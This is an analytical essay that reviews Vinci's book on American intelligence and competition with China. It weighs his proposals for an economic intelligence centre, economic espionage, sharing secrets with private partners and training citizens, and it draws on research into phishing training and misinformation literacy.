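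This is a forecast. Vinci cited no case of China using a chatbot in this way, and he gave a reason to doubt that it can yet. He said DeepSeek's developers drew on ChatGPT and on mostly Western text, so their model has absorbed Western assumptions. China can stop it from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre but cannot yet censor its underlying assumptions about liberty or markets. If he is right, the Chinese government has only crude control over the chatbot's arguments. This is limited comfort, because a campaign to change one opinion would need less control than one to change someone's whole outlook.

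Despite his warning, Vinci wants the government to play a limited role in countering foreign influence. He says agencies should shut down operations by foreign intelligence services but should not monitor what Americans read. He told Miller that even an American who works for a foreign service has a right to speak, and he supports closing the federal intelligence office that dealt with foreign influence. Beyond shutting down foreign operations, he relies on teaching citizens to protect themselves. His support for closing the office is in tension with his call to shut down these operations, because agencies must find them first, and losing a specialist office makes that harder.

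### A centre for economic intelligence

Vinci first recommends moving people and money into scientific and economic intelligence. He includes genetics because he considers DNA collection by Chinese companies such as BGI Genomics a major threat. He proposes a National Economic Defense Center to coordinate the economic work.

He had called for such a centre in 2019, at an event covered in FedScoop's *Does the US need an economic threat monitoring center?*. He said then that the government's economic intelligence was "not even in the same league as tiny hedge funds". The centre, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, would combine the powers and skills of many agencies to watch for hacking, theft of intellectual property and unfair competition by state-backed companies.

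Suppose a Chinese investor offers to buy part of an American battery company. The Treasury examines the purchase. The FBI may be investigating one of the company's engineers, and the NSA may have noticed hackers testing the company's network. Each agency sees something that might be innocent, and the centre would combine what they know.

A separate proposal in War on the Rocks describes the same gap, arguing that no department has a complete picture of what adversaries are doing in the economy. The Director of National Intelligence set up an office for economic security in 2023, but according to the article it is too small for the job.

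At the 2019 event, audience members objected that close cooperation between government and business would create conflicts of interest and give the state influence over the market. This is a serious problem, because if the centre warned one battery company about a hacking campaign but not its competitor, the warning could determine which of them survived. The centre would need rules about whom to warn, and agencies are not used to writing such rules.

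A centre might also repeat a mistake identified by the 9/11 Commission, which was to leave nobody in charge. In 2019 Vinci wanted to combine agencies' authorities, which might solve this. The book, as quoted in Gerstell's *From OSS to AI*, describes a centre that would "coordinate all governmental economic intelligence", which is weaker than being in charge. There may also be less intelligence to coordinate, since ITIF says that changing priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have weakened the government's ability to detect Chinese theft. ITIF also wants the government to act before thefts occur, by blacklisting complicit Chinese universities and tightening controls on investment.

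### Should America steal secrets too?

According to the summary accompanying Keen On America's *The Vinci Code*, Vinci believes the United States must develop the ability to conduct economic espionage, which it has long been reluctant to do. This could mean spying on China's chip industry so that a president knows how soon it will catch up, or stealing a Chinese chip design and giving it to an American manufacturer.

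Informing the president about foreign industry is ordinary intelligence work, though Vinci thinks there is too little of it. Stealing for companies would break with American policy. A directive President Obama issued in 2014 bars the agencies from collecting foreign commercial secrets to give American firms a competitive advantage. Vinci's reasoning on One Decision supports the milder approach of informing leaders. He said that presidents and generals need to understand economics and technology to make better decisions and stay out of wars. A government that spied for its companies would also have to choose which of several competing chipmakers got a stolen design. That choice is easier for a state that owns or directs its industry.

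### Sharing with companies and non-profits

The agencies learned after 9/11 to share more with one another. Vinci told the Council on Foreign Relations that they must now work with companies, non-profits and ordinary people, because those are the targets. A laboratory, for example, needs to know about a spying threat before it can guard against it.

He concedes that this is "probably the hardest nut to crack". Any large organisation may contain an insider threat, someone with legitimate access who betrays it. Companies and non-profits also employ foreign nationals, some of whom an adversary may be able to pressure. Vinci said the government would have to find "some means" of handling secrets across a range of people that includes private individuals, but he did not say what.

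The companies that most need warnings are the ones China most wants to penetrate, so an agency that shares a secret with them may be passing it to China. Ding worked at Google, which has far more money for security than a small laboratory or charity.

On the same panel, Cardillo called the security clearance system "flat broke". He said his bank flags unusual spending at once, while the government sends someone every five or six years to ask whether he has done anything wrong. He suggested clearing more people, accepting more risk and monitoring those people more continuously, which might help a little. This could work for a company's security staff, but it would be hard to apply to a charity's volunteers, and few people would accept such monitoring in return for an occasional warning.

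Weiner, the New York police official, thought the main problem was that federal agencies don't listen enough to private partners who have useful information. She said the agencies do share more than they used to. Listening is safer than sharing because it exposes fewer secrets. The government could also publish more unclassified information. For example, the cybersecurity agency withheld the 2022 report on phone networks even though it was unclassified.

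### Can America treat China simply as an enemy?

Vinci's book calls China an "existential threat". Glenn Gerstell, general counsel of the NSA from 2015 to 2020, says in his review that this view of China is "not a nuanced one". China is also an indispensable trading partner, and Gerstell wanted the book to explore what that means for intelligence. American companies operate throughout China, which creates opportunities to collect information but also complicates operations against China. North Korea doesn't present this problem because hardly anyone trades with it.

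Vinci has since told One Decision that he is a China hawk, but that because the two economies are so connected, "all weapons are grenades and not bullets". If America stops selling semiconductors to China, it hurts its own companies and may push China to make its own chips sooner, which would end America's leverage. A Chinese depression would hurt every other economy too. Vinci also thinks the connection makes total war less likely, and he worries about what will happen if both countries succeed in becoming independent of each other.

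That is more nuanced than the view Gerstell found in the book. But it concerns trade, so Gerstell's point about intelligence still holds. If American companies become regular partners of the intelligence community, Chinese officials will have a better reason to treat the companies' employees in Shanghai as spies. Vinci's plan for sharing secrets could therefore endanger some of the people and businesses it is meant to protect.

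Cardillo is less worried about losing. At the Council on Foreign Relations, an audience member asked how well American industry could resist foreign spying after Salt Typhoon. Cardillo praised industry's innovation and willingness to take risks. He said he had "no interest in out-China-ing China" and wanted to "out-America China" by betting more on private companies, with proper oversight. This is a good argument for competing through invention instead of state direction, but it doesn't answer the question, because an innovative company can still be bad at protecting its work from spies.

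The bet also depends on companies wanting what the government wants. William Flynn and Marc Polymeropoulos, a retired CIA officer, raise this problem in Engelsberg Ideas' *Can the CIA keep up?* (2026), where they argue independently for a shift much like Vinci's. They think the CIA must adjust to technological and economic competition with China as thoroughly as it once did to terrorism. But private companies now develop almost all of the important technology, and the two men write that the investors funding them, though some are patriotic, invest for profit and a good price when they sell, not to strengthen the country.

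## What did reviewers make of the book and its call for citizens to become spies?

Vinci leaves much of the defence against foreign influence to ordinary Americans, writing that "to counter it, we must all become spies" (quoted by Gerstell). The publisher calls this Vinci's "boldest argument" on the book's NetGalley page, and Phil Gentile (2026), in *The Military Reading Room*, sees the call to the American people as the book's central purpose. Readers have also questioned this part of the book most.

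### What would citizens do?

The habits Vinci recommends to citizens in interviews involve very little spying and are closer to counterintelligence and analysis. He wants people to be careful with their data, check where a claim comes from and notice when someone is trying to manipulate them.

His main technique is triangulation, which means comparing reports from independent sources. Suppose five social media accounts post a video claiming that a town's water is poisoned. An analyst would ask where each account got it. If all five copied it from one anonymous account that opened last week, they count as a single source, and the analyst would next find out what the water company and the local newspaper know.

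An audience member at the Council on Foreign Relations worried about people who grant an app every permission it requests. Vinci answered that training would teach them to see foreign data collection as a threat, and that they would then install protective tools themselves. He would start this training as early as grade school, because children that young already get cybersecurity lessons.

Some of his examples are more ambitious. He told From the Crows' Nest that anyone can join investigations like those of Bellingcat, a group that has used open sources to study war crimes in Libya and Russian actions in Ukraine. He said Wikipedia is almost an intelligence agency of this kind, since volunteers collect, analyse, write up and distribute information. Thinking aloud, he also suggested that people's phones might help detect hostile drones.

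The publisher goes further and says that citizens have a responsibility to "reclaim intelligence missions". That is riskier than self-defence, because an amateur investigator can ruin a stranger's life, while someone who misjudges a video mostly misleads himself. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users trying to help wrongly named a missing student as a suspect. Weiner, the New York police official, also saw obvious problems of coordination now that some private companies run human sources, which used to be mainly the CIA's work.

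### Why not leave it to the agencies?

Vinci's first reason is scale. He told One Decision that American counterintelligence officers pursue individual spies, an approach that cannot work when foreign services collect data on hundreds of millions of people.

His second reason is that he would not want the FBI or CIA to censor a story, even if they knew Russian or Chinese intelligence had planted it. He also doesn't think anyone wants the CIA telling them what to read or which app to install. When Americans knowingly spread a foreign service's disinformation, he wants private groups to trace the campaign, publish what they find and let people decide whether to keep listening. He likes the community notes on X, where users add corrections to misleading posts, but he would prefer a system that no company controls.

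Vinci is right that the First Amendment protects much of this speech. But American law also requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register and disclose it. Prosecutors can charge someone for hiding the relationship without taking down any broadcasts, so the government has options besides censoring the speech or doing nothing.

Vinci models his proposal on the spread of cybersecurity training. In 1993, he says, 99 per cent of Americans would not have known what cybersecurity was. Companies, non-profits and sometimes the government then taught people to change their passwords and watch for phishing. Companies paid for much of this because a hacked computer costs them money. They have less reason to protect an employee's mind or family, so Vinci would have schools and non-profits do most of the new teaching, with a small role for the federal government.

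He expects support from across the political spectrum because everyone sees some version of the problem, even if some worry more about Russia and others about China. That may be optimistic, because teachers need examples, and many school boards would argue over a lesson on Russian interference in the 2016 election.

### Three sceptical responses

Gerstell doubts that putting more of the burden of national security on individuals is "desirable, realistic, or likely to be effective", though he writes that no one could object to people being more careful about surveillance, privacy and cyber risks.

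Vinci's own examples support that doubt. He mentions hackers who steal personal information from credit bureaus and insurance companies. A strong password can't protect a patient's medical records on an insurer's computers, and Verizon's customers could not have kept Salt Typhoon out of its network. The audience member who asked about app permissions had also asked how to control the platforms and data brokers that sell personal information, but Vinci answered only the question about education. Weiner came closer to answering the question about platforms and brokers, saying that people willingly give private companies "every bit of sensitive information about them imaginable", and that the Constitution does not restrain those companies as it restrains the government. A law limiting what brokers may sell would protect people whether or not they had taken a class.

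Dearlove, the former MI6 chief, thought public training might be feasible because social media can reach so many people so quickly. But he expected "quite a lot of resistance socially" until people understood how serious the problem was. He also said it would take a government that understood the threat and was willing to act. He and Vinci agree on the training but differ on who would start it, since Vinci wants the federal government to stay in the background.

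Andrew Keen, a broadcaster and technology author, was the least persuaded. Introducing his interview with Vinci on Keen On America, he described the outlook as "paranoia layered upon paranoia layered upon more paranoia" and added, "I'm not buying it." He also joked that he was too busy with his show to be James Bond.

Keen wrote a short introduction, not a review, and he gave no evidence that the threats are imaginary. His doubt about whether China is hacking Americans' data looks weak after the Salt Typhoon hacks. But the joke about being busy is a better objection than it looks, because Vinci's plan needs hundreds of millions of people to give time and attention to a danger most of them never see.

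### Does cybersecurity training work?

None of these critics examined the comparison with cybersecurity. Phishing is a good test of it, because Vinci uses phishing as an example and researchers can measure who clicks on a fake message.

For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran an eight-month randomised trial at UC San Diego Health. They sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees and studied two common kinds of training, the mandatory annual course and the "embedded" training that appears on screen when someone falls for a simulated attack.

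Employees who had recently taken the annual course did not do significantly better than the rest. Embedded training improved results by only 1.7 percent, and few employees completed the lessons, according to heise's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*. The researchers concluded that organisations should not expect training, as commonly provided now, to protect them substantially.

An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), was more discouraging. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun sent simulated attacks to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. Embedded training did not make people more resistant, and it could make them more likely to fall for an attack. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), another study of embedded training inside a company, suggests this may be because the training can leave employees with misunderstandings and too much confidence. Rewards for good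 behaviour did not help.

The trials measure what another lesson adds for employees who had probably heard warnings about suspicious emails for years, while Vinci is thinking of people who have never heard of the threat. The results therefore don't prove that decades of public education achieved nothing. But much of the progress in computer security came from engineers, whose spam filters, automatic updates and login codes protect even careless people. Vinci's comparison gives the training too much credit, and there is no similar automatic protection for a person's political judgement.

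One of Lain and colleagues' findings does support Vinci. When employees could report suspicious emails, their reports quickly exposed new phishing campaigns. Employees kept reporting over long periods, and the extra work for the company was acceptable. A few alert people can therefore warn everyone else, even if most remain easy to fool.

This would be harder to do with propaganda. A company's security team can examine a reported email and delete every copy. Vinci would not want a federal agency to do that with political posts, and people often disagree about whether a post is propaganda. Community notes are probably the nearest equivalent, since volunteers add information and leave the post up.

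### Can people learn to spot misinformation?

Vinci's proposal to teach people to check sources is better supported. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, a 2022 study by Sam Wineburg and colleagues, tested this kind of teaching in an urban school district. Over six 50-minute lessons, teachers taught students in high-school government classes to leave an unfamiliar website and search for what others said about it, as professional fact-checkers do. This method is close to Vinci's triangulation. The 271 students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning students at random, so other differences between the classes may explain some of the gain.

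In a randomised test published in 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some American adults a short list of tips for spotting false news, modelled on a Facebook campaign, then asked all participants to judge the accuracy of real and false headlines. Of those who had seen the tips, 24 per cent rated a false headline as accurate, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. The tips improved people's ability to tell real headlines from false ones by 26.5 per cent, and some of the improvement was still measurable several weeks later. In India, the tips helped a highly educated online sample at first, but the effect faded. The tips had no effect in a mostly rural area.

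The tips also made people somewhat less willing to believe genuine headlines, though the effect was smaller than for false ones. This lends some support to Keen's complaint about paranoia. Lessons that taught Americans to distrust everything would help any foreign intelligence service with that aim.

Both studies show that inexpensive lessons can improve a specific skill, but neither tested whether they help against the persuasive chatbots Vinci warns about. Checking a website's reputation is little help when a trusted assistant gives accurate facts but leaves out contrary ones. Schools could still reasonably teach source-checking, since it is useful against ordinary fraud and errors as well as spies.

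### Gerstell on the rest of the book

Gerstell, the NSA's former top lawyer, recommends the book despite his doubts about citizen spies. He calls it excellent and well written, and praises its history of the agencies and its clear explanations of technology. He thinks it would especially suit students, general readers and congressional staff. The Cipher Brief gave the book four out of four "trench coats".

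The reviewer warns that specialists will find the main argument familiar. He mentions Zegart's 2022 book and his own 2019 *New York Times* article about how the digital revolution would force intelligence agencies to adapt. He finds the depth of Vinci's account and its call to citizens distinctive, though he trusts the call least.

He also says that most of the examples come from satellite imagery, as one might expect from a former NGA official, and that the book has less about how technology affects the NSA's intercepts and the CIA's human sources. This gap is significant because success in automating image analysis is weak evidence that the analysis of intercepts can be automated. NGA counts things visible from above, and it is easy to check whether a machine has correctly found aircraft in a photograph. An analyst reading an intercepted conversation has to decide whether the speakers are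 lying, joking or speaking in code.

Gerstell found little in the book on the potential benefits of quantum computing, which can solve some problems much faster than ordinary computing. Vinci said more about its dangers on One Decision. He expects quantum computers to break "all previous encryption", though he didn't know whether that was one year away or ten. He worries more about a terrorist group or a small revolutionary state having such a machine than about Russia or China. He also imagines ordinary people reading old government secrets and private messages, and becoming angry enough at what they find to cause revolutions.

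Quantum computers threaten the public-key methods that strangers use to set up a secure connection online, but they are much less of a threat to encryption with long shared keys, so "all" is too strong. The United States published its first standards for quantum-resistant encryption in 2024. Those standards protect new messages but not ones a foreign service has already copied, so the danger is greatest from a country that stores everything it can intercept. By that reasoning, Vinci should worry more about China than he does.

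### The Trump administration's changes

Gerstell's last complaint is that the book went to press too early to discuss how President Trump's changes to the agencies' programmes and staff might affect the country's ability to meet the threats Vinci describes.

Several of those changes reduced federal work against foreign influence. In a February 2025 memo, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and limited criminal charges under the foreign-agent registration law to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The limit on charges weakens the main alternative to censorship. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed his department's office for countering foreign disinformation, which he accused of helping to censor Americans. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that she would close the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which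 she called redundant, and move its core functions elsewhere.

Vinci approves of closing offices like the Foreign Malign Influence Center because he thinks Americans dislike having a federal intelligence agency monitor the politics they read about.

But the closures make his plan for citizens harder to carry out. He wants private groups to warn people when a campaign leads back to a foreign intelligence service, which means someone has to trace it there first. Volunteers can notice that a hundred accounts post the same sentence, but proving who pays for the accounts often takes bank records, intercepted messages or a platform's private data. Americans learned much of what they know about Russia's 2016 operation from federal indictments and congressional investigations. An agency can publish such findings without removing anyone's posts, so the government could help citizens judge for themselves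 and still avoid the censorship Vinci fears.

### Reviews, endorsements and friendly interviews

Much of the praise for the book comes from people who were helping to promote it or had worked with its author. Before publication, the publisher collected endorsements from the former national security adviser H.R. McMaster, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius and Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*. McMaster said the book should be "read, discussed, and, most importantly, heeded". Well-informed people were willing to endorse the book publicly, but publishers print only favourable comments.

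Interviewers have also praised the book. Ken Miller called it "phenomenal" and told listeners to put it at the top of their reading lists. Bart Gellman, who chaired the Council on Foreign Relations panel, called it "really outstanding" while saying he had not finished it. Cardillo called it "essential" on that panel and credited Vinci with changing both NGA and the wider intelligence community. Cardillo knows Vinci's work better than any reviewer does, but he also hired him, so he is partly defending his own decision when he praises the results.

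Gentile and Gerstell both reviewed the book. Gentile writes that readers who want a book about the pressures on intelligence agencies "won't go wrong" with this one. Gerstell's review is more useful because he sets out specific weaknesses and still recommends the book.

The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, regularly reviews new books on espionage. Vinci's book is not listed in the CIA's *Media Reviewed in 2025* (2025), which is unsurprising because the book came out at the end of October. It is also missing from the unclassified contents of the next two issues, *Studies in Intelligence Vol. 70, No. 1* (2026) and *Vol. 70, No. 2* (2026), although the first includes reviews of several books on AI and war.
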